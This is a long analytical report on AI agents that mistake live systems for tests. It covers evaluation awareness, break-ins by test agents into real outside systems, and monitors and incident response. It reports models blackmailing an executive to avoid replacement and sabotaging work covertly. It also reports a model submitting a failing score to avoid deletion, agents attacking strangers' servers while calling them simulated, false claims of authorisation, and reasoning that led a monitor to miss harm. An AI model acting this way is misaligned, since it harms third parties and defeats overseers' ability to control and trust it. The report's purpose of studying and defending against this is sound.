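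In 500 runs, Opus 4 concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8 per cent of the time and in real use 21.4 per cent of the time. It gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of the runs it called an evaluation and in 55.1 per cent of those it called real.

The notice may have mattered more than either verdict. Even if Opus 4 had used blackmail in every run where it reached no verdict, its overall rate would have been just under 30 per cent. Without the notice, the rate was at least 86 per cent in the main versions where the model faced replacement. Raising the question seems to have reduced blackmail at least as much as forbidding it did. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real unless prompted to think about it.

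One weakness of the comparison is that Opus 4 sorted the runs itself. Whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail, and its written verdict may not have reflected what drove its behaviour. An experiment that changes a model's awareness directly is better evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced that behaviour. Both results suggest that a model which recognises a test will look safer than it is.

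### When "it's only a simulation" went with harm

The 2026 break-ins seem to show the reverse. Mythos 5 published malware on the real internet while calling it simulated, and in Anthropic's later simulations, every case of severe harm came with a similar statement.

A third result fits neither pattern. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in a fictional AI laboratory where a planned experiment went against an objection the model had already raised. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced a suspicion that it was being evaluated, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. There were too few runs to show a difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced such suspicions more often than any other model, and it was the only one to act covertly, apart from one run by another model. Lynch and colleagues point out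 that it may have done both because it recognised the scenario as a test.

The results are easier to reconcile if "this is a test" can mean two things. A model may conclude that somebody is checking whether it behaves well, which is a reason to behave well, or that nobody involved is real, so its actions can't hurt anyone. Opus 4's notice encouraged the first conclusion. A capture-the-flag prompt encourages the second, because the model already has instructions to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues measure the two separately for this reason.

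This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by giving the same model each belief in turn. The direction of causation is also uncertain. A model set on finishing its task may call its surroundings simulated because that lets it continue, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. In that case the statement is partly an excuse, and labeling the environment "real" would remove the excuse but not the model's drive to finish the task.

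### How often models suspect a test

Not telling a model that it is in a test helps only if the model can't work that out itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI reports the same trend in its newer models.

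Considering a possibility is a lenient measure, since a careful person might consider it too, and a stricter measure gives a lower figure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. The audit found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that information readers can't use the 43 per cent figure to correct the other results.

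Models also suspect they are being tested much more often than they mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer and disclosed more. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap in AISI's simulated security challenges. It rarely raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted, but when researchers asked what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers included testing alignment. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question. Even so, an evaluator who finds no mention of a test in the chain of thought could easily be wrong to conclude that the model took the situation for real.

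### What to tell a model during a test

One policy is to label every test. For staging work and most tests of ability, this has few drawbacks and prevents accidents. Labels can still distort ability tests, since IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. If Opus 4's 6.5 per cent is representative, the problem is much greater for tests of conduct. If every test has a label, a model can also infer from a missing label that it is live, so a model inclined to misbehave only in live use would know when to do so. Users can write the label too, for example by typing "This is only a test" after a model refuses a request.

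The opposite policy is to label nothing and make tests as realistic as possible. AISI is working on more realistic simulations. It left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because the model too often recognised that they were simulated. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, partly so that they can alter a model's internal activity during a test. This method is already in use for Claude Mythos Preview and would work even on a model that recognises realistic tests, but few outside evaluators have the access it requires.

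Making tests realistic takes effort and also creates risks. A mistake in the network becomes more dangerous when an unlabelled test looks exactly like a live system. If a model learns about convincing fakes in training or from what people publish, it may also be more likely to treat a real situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues report that some models already describe live use as a simulation, and recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model had called its surroundings simulated.

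A compromise is to tell the agent truthfully what it may do, without saying whether the environment is real. For example, the prompt for a hacking exercise could list three machines the agent may attack and forbid everything else, without mentioning simulations. Anthropic's August advice points toward this approach, as does the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which cheema quotes as asking Claude to act consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Such a prompt stays true even if someone leaves a connection open, and the same wording works in live use.

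Stating the scope can change what a test measures. If an evaluator tells a model not to blackmail anyone, the test shows whether the model obeys, but no longer shows what it would do if nobody had forbidden blackmail. This loss mostly affects tests of conduct, which evaluators can run with invented people in a sealed sandbox. Evaluators have less reason to leave the scope vague in tests of hacking ability. Even when the scope is clear, a test of conduct usually has to contain falsehoods, such as a fictional executive having an affair, so evaluators can promise to be truthful about the scope but usually not about everything in the test.

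The most ambitious option is a signal that developers never use falsely. A developer would choose a mark, commit to attaching it only to true statements, and train its models to know about the commitment. Tests could still contain invented emails and imitation websites, but no test would contain a false statement with the mark. If an agent reached a stranger's server, a monitor could send it a marked message that the server was real. A model with good reasons to doubt everything else could still rely on marked statements.

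The developer could make the signal verifiable by adding a digital signature to each message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the message was genuine. The signed text would need to include the run's number and the time, so that nobody could reuse a message from one run in another. But a model can't easily check a signature without a tool, and whoever controls the environment can fake the tool's answer. The harness would therefore have to check the signature and deliver the message through a channel that users, web pages and tool outputs can't write to. The model would still have to trust the harness, but that is much better than trusting text on a web page.

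Somebody will eventually steal the key or find a way to imitate the mark. A forged "this is only a test" could lead an agent to destroy a company's database, while a forged "this is live, stop" would only waste a run. The signal should therefore only restrict an agent, never give it permission. Developers would also have to avoid sending it at the start of every live session, because agents could then recognize every test by its absence.

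An honest mistake would damage a mark of guaranteed truth as much as a lie would. Anthropic believed what it told its models about internet access, but if those prompts had carried such a mark, the mark would have been worthless once the first break-in became public. A marked statement should come from a measurement, such as an actual attempt to reach an outside address, and never from someone's belief about the settings.

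Researchers are also used to telling models false things, often for good reasons. The line that stopped Mythos 5's original upload plan was false, because the replay touched no real system. Researchers would not be allowed to use the reserved mark in an experiment like that. To find out how a model responds to a true "this is live", developers would have to send it from a live system, perhaps one belonging to a company that had volunteered, with the agent's network access limited to that system.

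## How an agent should act when it cannot tell

Few agents will receive verified confirmation that a system is live. More often, an agent sees conflicting evidence, such as the word "staging" in its prompt and a table of orders whose newest entry is four minutes old. It has to continue, check or stop before it knows whether the system is live. The right choice depends on how likely the system is to be live and how serious a mistake would be.

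### A rule from costs

Suppose a company's agent is about to delete a database that it takes for a test copy. Let p be the probability that the database is live, H the harm if the agent deletes a live one, and c the cost of checking first. Assume that checking settles the question, so the agent deletes a test copy and leaves a live database alone. Checking then costs c whatever the answer, while acting at once costs p × H on average. Acting at once is better only when

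p × H < c, or equivalently p < c / H.

If asking takes $20 of somebody's time and losing the live database would cost $200,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the database is live exceeds 1 in 10,000. If an agent puts that chance at 5 per cent, which is 500 times the threshold, acting without asking saves $20 but carries an expected loss of $10,000.

In the PyPI case, Anthropic paused the transcript early on and asked Mythos 5 for the chance that the target was somebody's real system. The model gave the same estimate, 5 per cent. It had also said that it wouldn't take its next step against a real target, so Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. The model called the 5 a lazy hedge and cut it to 1 or 2 per cent at most, though it had received nothing new except the question. Even 1 per cent would be 100 times the threshold in the database example.

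The model also argued that its next step, registering a throwaway account, did no harm in itself. Almost any plan satisfies the rule if the agent splits it into small enough steps, so H has to include the harm that a step is meant to make possible.

The agent will have to guess H, but a rough guess is usually enough. If the guess of $200,000 is a hundred times too high, the threshold rises to 1 per cent, and 5 per cent is still five times the threshold. If H is $200,000 but nobody can answer until morning and the delay costs $500, the threshold is 0.25 per cent, and 5 per cent is twenty times that.

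The assumption that checking settles the question is less safe. Suppose a check recognises a live system nine times in ten and never mistakes a test system for a live one. An agent that starts at 5 per cent and gets a reassuring result should now put the chance at

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5 per cent,

which is still about fifty times over the threshold. It would need three such checks to get below 1 in 10,000, and they would have to be able to fail for different reasons. Asking the same database for its name three times is really one check.

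Reducing H is often easier than reducing p. If the agent moves the records into an archive instead of deleting them, a mistake might cost $200, because somebody has to move them back. The threshold is then 10 per cent, so an agent that estimates p at 5 per cent can go ahead without asking anyone.

### How evidence should move the estimate

The agent can take new evidence into account most easily by using odds. A 5 per cent probability that the system is live equals odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the agent then sees the four-minute-old order and judges that such an order is 20 times more likely in a live system than in a test one. It multiplies the odds by 20 and gets 20 to 19, a probability of about 51 per cent.

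The order also has a real postcode and a working phone number. If the agent multiplies by 20 again for these, it gets 400 to 19, or about 95 per cent. But if the programmer has set up staging to receive a copy of each live order as it comes in, the time, the postcode and the phone number all have the same cause, and the agent has counted one sign twice. For each further sign, it should ask how much likelier that sign is in a live system than in staging, *given what it has already seen*. Once it has seen a fresh order, a real postcode may add very little.

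Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and explained away each sign separately. At different points it supposed that text-message services might be simulated and that a cryptocurrency payment company might have a button for fake payments. Either could exist in a simulation, but unrelated signs are stronger evidence together. If an agent starts out 5 per cent sure that it is on the real internet, three unrelated signs that are each only four times as likely there as in a simulation should raise that to 77 per cent (odds of 64 to 19). An agent that dismisses them one at a time stays at 5 per cent.

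An agent could explain all the signs by supposing that somebody built an imitation of most of the internet. That hypothesis is legitimate, but the agent has to compare it with the alternative that somebody left a connection open by mistake, which happens far more often.

When Mythos 5 found genuine web domains, it concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". If one result of a test would lower p, another possible result must raise it. An agent breaks this rule if it takes crude details as signs of a simulation and convincing details as signs of an elaborate one, because then no observation can raise p. An agent can guard against this error by writing down, before it looks, what it would expect to see on a live system and what it would expect to see on a test system.

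### What to do, in order

Before it estimates anything, the agent should ask whether the action is authorised whichever environment it is in. If it isn't, the agent shouldn't take it, whatever the value of p. This check would have stopped PocketOS's agent, since nobody had asked it to delete a volume. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. The model wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them. Even so, an agent in doubt has more reason to ask whether a step would be acceptable in both cases than whether it would work.

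If the action is authorised, the agent should look for ways to check whether the system is live that would do no harm if it is. It can read the database's name from the connection, look at the date of the newest record, or ask the person who set the task. It shouldn't try a key it has found to see what the key opens, or submit a form to see whether anyone replies, because those checks carry the same risk as the action itself.

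The next option is to take reversible steps. Many tools have a dry run, which lists what a command would change without changing it. An agent can also save a message as a draft instead of sending it, or archive a record instead of deleting it. Reversible steps can still do damage. For example, renaming a live database table takes a shop offline until somebody renames it back. Before taking such a step, the agent needs to know how to undo it and how to tell if it has to.

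If the agent still can't tell and the possible harm is still above the threshold, it should stop and report. A useful report contains the evidence that the environment is a test, the evidence that it is live, and the exact action the agent has put on hold. While waiting for an answer, the agent can work on any part of the task that doesn't depend on the answer.

Finally, the agent should record its assumptions, ideally before it acts. For example, it could write "Treated tea-staging-2 as a test copy because the prompt calls it one; newest order four minutes old; moved 3,900 orders to the archive at 14:10." This record would let the programmer find and reverse a mistake in minutes, and would show if the agent later lowered its estimate without new evidence.

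### A deletion, a form and a missing target

A tea shop's programmer has told an agent to clear old orders out of staging, and has authorised it to remove them only from the database tea-staging-2. The tool's result confirms the database's name, but the newest order is four minutes old. The name is good evidence of which database this is, but not of whether somebody has connected the live shop to it. The agent can look for orders the programmer has marked as tests, and it can ask her. If she is out, it can archive last year's orders, which the live shop could probably do without for an afternoon, and leave today's alone.

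The owner then asks the agent to try out a new supplier's order form. The page has no test banner. She can authorise an order with her own money, but "try out" doesn't clearly do so. The agent can read the page and the supplier's instructions without risk. A submitted form is hard to take back, so the agent should fill in every field and save a screenshot, but not submit the form. That may be all she wanted, and the agent can ask whether she also wants to order forty kilos of Assam. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police fails at the first step, because Anthropic was entitled to ask for invented examples but not to have anyone send invented evidence to the police.

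In the third case, the agent's target in a security exercise stops responding. Several Claude models faced roughly this problem. According to Anthropic, the internal research model scanned about 9,000 other targets before it broke into one.

An agent that can't find its target is authorised to attack only the machine it was given. It can harmlessly retry the same address and check whether it has damaged its own network settings, as the early version of Opus 4.6 had. It can also undo its own changes, since that step is reversible. If the target is still missing, the agent should either use any penalty-free way to quit that the evaluator has provided, or write that it lost the target and stop.

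A missing target is much better evidence of a fault than of a hidden route. Equipment fails, and some exercises have no permitted solution by design, including one that Anthropic has added to the tests it runs before releasing a model. An agent therefore can't assume that an exercise must have a solution and that there must be another way in.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Claude should behave and why, covers obstacles in long tasks, such as a failed test or a refused permission. Anthropic asks Claude to beware of reasoning that conveniently lets it finish, and to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Claude should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and err on the side of caution. It may also just report that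 it can't do the task as specified. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to stop at every doubt, since waiting for people takes a lot of time, but it thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage on side effects, meaning whatever an action changes besides its intended result. GPT has to assume that side effects are real until somebody explicitly tells it not to, even if the task looks like a simulation or evaluation or somebody has described it as one.

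The constitution mostly concerns how Claude reaches a conclusion about its surroundings, whereas under this passage of the Spec, the model should treat effects as real whatever it concludes. OpenAI's approach looks better for a mistake like Mythos 5's. A model gains nothing by convincing itself that it is in a simulation, and a tester can more easily check whether it treated effects as real than whether it reasoned carefully. Anthropic's passage covers more kinds of mistake, though. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but wrongly thought it was in scope, and the warning about deciding that a boundary doesn't apply fits that case well.

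An evaluator who needs the exception in OpenAI's wording should limit it to named machines. Describing an exercise as a simulation, as Anthropic's prompts did, wouldn't trigger the exception. An instruction to treat everything as simulated presumably would, and if the agent had an open connection, that instruction could lead to the same break-ins.

Mowshowitz finds it odd that the passage mentions only side effects, and thinks it should cover all effects. He has a point, because in the PyPI case publishing the package was the plan itself, and a model that read the rule narrowly could have applied it only to the fifteen systems that installed the package. OpenAI probably didn't intend that reading, but a few more words would rule it out.

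Mowshowitz also regrets that the October revision of the Spec moved the principle on irreversible actions from root to user level. GPT must follow root-level rules whatever anyone tells it, but a user can override user-level ones. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents in September 2025. An agent should work within an agreed scope, like a consultant with a contract that covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also keep irreversible actions to a minimum, disclose them, and prefer steps it can undo. Letting users override the second principle makes sense when a programmer doesn't care what happens to her own scratch database, but not when the agent could harm a stranger's server, because she can't accept that harm on the stranger's behalf. According to Mowshowitz, the new rule about treating effects as real is at root level,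 so it may still give the stranger some protection.

Neither company wants an agent that asks about everything. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. At the tea shop, the agent could choose a name for the archive without asking, but it shouldn't decide for itself that the orders are disposable.

A numerical rule fits OpenAI's approach more easily than Anthropic's. In the constitution, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgment to strict decision procedures. Its announcement of the document acknowledges that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but adds that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. The numerical rule has this weakness if an agent invents a precise p and H and trusts the product. It works better as a check on judgment,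 since it identifies an agent that acknowledges a 5 per cent chance of disaster but carries on.

Publishing guidance doesn't ensure that agents follow it. The constitution came out in January, and the first three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in April or later. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

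Some evidence suggests that agents behave better in ordinary use than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, which was helpful if the stated purpose was correct and harmful if it was wrong. The models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose also had the largest gaps between evaluation and use.

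These results support OpenAI's rule only in part. An agent that treats every effect as real doesn't need to know whether it is in a test. But it may still guess at what its operator wants to see, and that guess seems to matter more. An agent that thinks an exercise rewards persistence may read a warning as part of the puzzle. Operators should therefore state in the prompt what to do at an obstacle, so that the agent doesn't have to infer this from what it thinks the exercise is for.

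### Objections to the rule

Most steps don't need a check. Reading a file or running a calculation, for example, could do almost no harm on a live system, so H is tiny and the agent should go ahead under the rule. An agent that checked before every step would be useless, because at $20 each, the checks on a task of a thousand steps would cost $20,000. The answer to a check also lasts until the connection changes, so an agent that has confirmed which database it is using doesn't have to ask again before each deletion.

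Security exercises seem harder, since every attack would be harmful against a real target and a cautious agent might refuse to attack at all. A list of permitted machines solves most of this problem. If the listed machines belong to the evaluator, the evaluator has accepted the damage, and the agent can attack them with full force without deciding whether they are "real". If an exercise tests whether the agent can discover machines that nobody told it about, the evaluator can permit a range of addresses within a closed network instead of naming each machine. A list does rule out exercises in which the agent is supposed to go anywhere the network allows, but those are the exercises in which agents reached outsiders' systems.

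A more serious problem is that the agent supplies p, and its estimate may be biased. The rule still works if the bias is moderate, because an estimate of 1 per cent leads to the same decision as 5. It doesn't help when the agent declares itself certain, as Mythos 5 usually did when Anthropic pressed it. The programmer can deal with this by having the harness reject any p below, say, 1 per cent unless a measurement of the connection supports it. If a check costs $20, the rule then requires one before any action that could do more than $2,000 of harm. She can list those actions in advance and have the harness enforce the list, so that the agent's opinion of its surroundings no longer affects the result.

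The floor also makes the rule cruder, because the agent will have to run checks in many sandboxes it had already identified correctly. The programmer also has to keep the list up to date. She can avoid most of the unnecessary checks by having the harness make the measurement at the start of each session.

More checks may mean more questions, and people who answer many questions start to approve everything. The value of c should include the expected loss from this. Suppose each extra question raises the chance that the owner later approves a $200,000 mistake without checking by 1 in 10,000. That adds $20 to c, which brings it to $40 and doubles the threshold to 1 in 5,000. An agent whose estimate is 5 per cent should still ask. Checks that need no person cost little and don't add to this risk, so the agent should run all of those before asking the owner, and should group related questions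 together.

Alarms need a different version of the rule. For a deletion, treating the system as live means holding back. For an alarm it means responding, and the delay while somebody checks can do the harm. Let L be the damage that a real emergency would do during the check, and F the cost of responding to a false one. Leaving aside the cost of the check, which somebody should make either way, responding first is better when

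(1 − p) × F < p × L.

Suppose an agent that guards a company's customer records sees somebody copying them. It thinks this is probably a drill, with a 5 per cent chance of a real theft. If a real thief would do $20,000 of damage while the agent waited for someone to confirm, waiting costs $1,000 on average. Cutting the connection for a few minutes might cost $50 if the theft isn't real, so the agent should cut it at once and then ask whether this is a drill. Telling every customer about a theft that never happened might cost $100,000, so the agent should wait for the answer before doing that.

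For a missile alert, L is so large that even a small p can justify responding before the check is complete. The officer in Hawaii believed the attack was real and so made a reasonable choice by this rule, which weighs harms but can't correct a mistaken belief.

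## Detecting that a test has reached live systems, and repairing the damage

An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test has no reason to report that it has reached live systems. The people running the test have to find out some other way, and in 2026 that often took months. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine in January, and Anthropic discovered this in August. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July, the earliest from April. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

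Most of the affected organisations noticed nothing. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July cases, and neither had detected the break-in. But Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that the attack had come from its test. PyPI's security systems also removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour. Evaluators can't assume that other companies monitor their systems as closely as large software platforms do.

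### What to watch

The firm testing the tea shop's agent lets its copy of the shop connect to only one outside address. A connection to any other outside address is therefore a fault, and a firewall can report it without using AI or judging what the agent meant to do.

That alarm could also come early. In Anthropic's timeline, Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and published its package at about action 1,400. Opus 4.7 left much less time. It found the real company at action 1,816 and was downloading users' email addresses by action 1,841. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so at an even pace those 25 actions took between 7 and 25 minutes. A person who is away from their desk when the alert arrives may well respond too late. Software therefore has to block the action first and alert a person afterwards. The monitor that Anthropic built after the July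 cases blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone.

The firm should also watch which credentials the agent uses. If the task needs two, the use of a third should set off an alarm, even if that credential works. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise, and PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file.

The monitor needs the same list of permitted targets as the agent, because in a hacking exercise the address may be the only difference between an attack on the right machine and an attack on the wrong one. Anthropic's four prompts contained no such list, so a monitor that read them would have had nothing to compare the addresses with.

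Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is likely to miss rare events. If an evaluator reviews one transcript in ten, a break-in that happens in a single run has a 90 per cent chance of going unread.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking the agent whether it has left the test would be easier, but when Anthropic tried this on the recorded runs, Opus 4.6 never said that the machines it was attacking belonged to unrelated outsiders. When Anthropic paused the run and asked what the machines were, the model answered 79 per cent of the time that somebody had built them for the exercise, and otherwise that they were real systems whose owners were taking part. It always said it had authorisation.

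An agent's promises are also unreliable. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it then continued with the task, usually either arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence in any of the four cases, and the transcripts showed the attacks. The commands and their results are good evidence of what an agent did, but somebody should check the agent's commentary on them against the network log.

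### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's first search, in July, covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have got online. There were too many to read, and the company wanted to disclose its findings quickly, so it used an AI agent to search them. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which included the January break-in, in August while gathering material for METR.

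It then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training records and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

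Finding all four is mildly reassuring. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The result is also weak evidence about milder cases. Anthropic discovered the police tip less than three weeks after publishing the result.

Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read, which is much more reading than a firewall log from the night of the run would have required.

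### How monitors did on the recorded cases

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the recordings of the three July cases. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, as expected, since Anthropic had built them in response to these cases. Two monitors built for other purposes had more mixed results. One was auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, which judges each action before it runs. The other was an "offline" monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage.

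| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, model's reasoning included | Flagged about 1% of actions | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the case, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| Offline monitor, reasoning removed | About 50% | Not reported | No flags |

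Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor accepted this. Without the reasoning, the monitor judged the actions themselves and flagged about half of them. For the research model, though, the reasoning was useful, because the commands and results alone didn't clearly show that the model had harmed anyone.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would therefore fix one case but make the monitor miss the other. The testing firm could instead run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm, so that the reasoning can't suppress an alarm raised without it.

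If the 1 per cent figure covers the whole run, the monitor flagged about 19 actions. One flag would have been enough to catch the problem if somebody had investigated it, yet Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the case. Nineteen flags in such a long run may look like ordinary noise, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor flags exercises that stay within bounds. Without that number, the 50 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, since a monitor without access to the reasoning may flag half the actions in a legitimate hacking exercise.

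The misuse filters on Anthropic's public models detect hacking whether or not the target is the right one, so Anthropic can't use them in these evaluations. The filters would have stopped all three runs, but they reacted to the opening instructions, probably because those described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic tested the filters on the actions alone, they flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each run, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

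Anthropic suspects that auto mode blocked so little of the research model's attack because the run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. A list of permitted addresses would have given it a better basis for deciding what to block.

Staff also have to take alerts seriously. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. Staff at the New York Stock Exchange similarly explained away a failed check. The testing firm could require evidence before anyone closes an alert, such as a record of who owns the address the agent contacted.

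### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the firm's alarm goes off on a Friday night because the agent has left the test copy of the tea shop and logged in to a server that belongs to a real tea merchant in Leeds.

The firm should immediately stop the run and every other run of the same exercise, without waiting for proof of a break-in. Several runs can attack the same target, as when four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked one company. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, when it had found signs of internet access but had not yet identified the three cases.

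Next, the firm revokes all of its own credentials that the agent was using or could have copied. If the agent took the merchant's passwords, the merchant has to change them, so the firm should phone the merchant that night, even if it can't yet explain what happened.

Meanwhile, the firm has to preserve the records, including the full transcript, the network log and copies of the machines. Test environments often delete themselves on a schedule, so the firm has to switch off the scheduled deletion. Anthropic could find the January break-in when it looked in August because it still had the transcripts.

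When the firm notifies the merchant, it should say when the agent was active, which addresses it connected from, and which accounts and data it touched, and name a person to call back. Anthropic gave PyPI's team technical details for identifying the activity. Reaching people can take a while. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third organisation on 30 July, though it had notified everyone affected by September. A small company might also mistake an email about an AI break-in for a scam, which is another reason to phone.

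Stopping the agent doesn't remove what it left behind. The research model had put a remote-control script on a stranger's system, and Opus 4.6 had changed a machine's settings to make it easier to get into. The firm should tell the owner exactly what to look for and offer to help. It shouldn't log in to clean up on its own, because that would be a second unauthorised visit and could destroy evidence. The owner may be able to restore a deleted account from a backup, but nobody can undo the reading of private chat histories.

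The firm then searches its other runs for the same fault, starting with exercises that share a network template, a prompt or a supplier.

Finally, the company publishes what happened. Anthropic did this on 30 July, six days after identifying the cases, and later withdrew its view that they were mainly operational failures. Publishing quickly still seems worthwhile, even if parts of the report need correcting, because one company's disclosure can prompt another to look for its own cases. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A first report can describe the events and leave the explanation of the model's behaviour for later.

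### How fast the affected organisations heard

In the July cases, Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the break-ins, with a weekend in between. It told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, nine days after finding it and 81 days after Haiku 4.5 sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times quotes them as objecting to slow detection as well as slow reporting. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days.

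The nine days are harder to excuse, because a police force is easy to find. Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It was also dealing with cases at several other agencies, and Fortune reports that it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. That may explain the delay but doesn't justify it. The police website had marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic presumably couldn't have known that until the police checked. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those nine days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

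It isn't clear that any law set a deadline for reporting. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and that OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls. Anthropic's July and September accounts don't mention a legal duty to report, nor does the police statement as quoted in The Straits Times. The companies whose user data the models read may have had duties to their customers under data protection law, but they couldn't act on those duties until Anthropic told them.

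The Next Web also points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that searches its records thoroughly takes on duties that a competitor can avoid by searching less. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring evaluators to keep network logs and review them within, say, a week. The Next Web argues that almost no other developer could afford a search like Anthropic's. That is probably true of reading millions of old transcripts, but much smaller firms can afford to set up a firewall alert.

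### Rehearsing the alarm

The supervised escape attempt before a run shows whether the sandbox holds. The firm also needs to know whether its alarm works and how quickly people respond.

A firm can test whether its monitor detects attempts to reach the internet by setting up a harmless page outside the sandbox, such as one containing a random word on the firm's own public server. With no agent running, a script inside the exercise requests the page. The sandbox is closed at first, so the request should fail but still set off the alarm. The firm then opens a route to that one address and repeats the request. This time the page loads, as it would if somebody had left a connection open by mistake, and the monitor must detect the request.

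The firm records when the script made contact, when the alarm sounded, when a person answered, when the run stopped and when the last key was cancelled. A colleague plays the server's owner and notes when the firm calls. Suppose the alarm takes five seconds, the person on duty answers at 12 minutes and stops the run at 15, and cancelling the keys takes another hour because nobody has a list of them. Fifteen minutes might have been too slow for Opus 4.7, so the firm needs automatic blocking as well as a list of the keys.

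If the alarm sounds ten times out of ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of contacts with live systems, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. It would take about sixty successes in a row to make a miss rate above 5 per cent similarly unlikely. A script can make sixty requests overnight, but they should come from different machines and use different kinds of connection, or they will all test the same thing. Staff need only a few rehearsals, at least one of them at a weekend.

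A bare request for a web page doesn't test a monitor that reads transcripts, so the firm can instead run the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic has published, mixed with transcripts of exercises that stayed in scope. The mix lets the firm measure false alarms as well as misses.

People can also confuse the rehearsal with a real escape. One supervisor should know the rehearsal's time and the marker's address, and keep both from the people on duty. Any calls meant for "affected" companies should go to the colleague instead. If an alert shows a different address during the rehearsal, the supervisor should call off the rehearsal and tell everyone that the escape is real.
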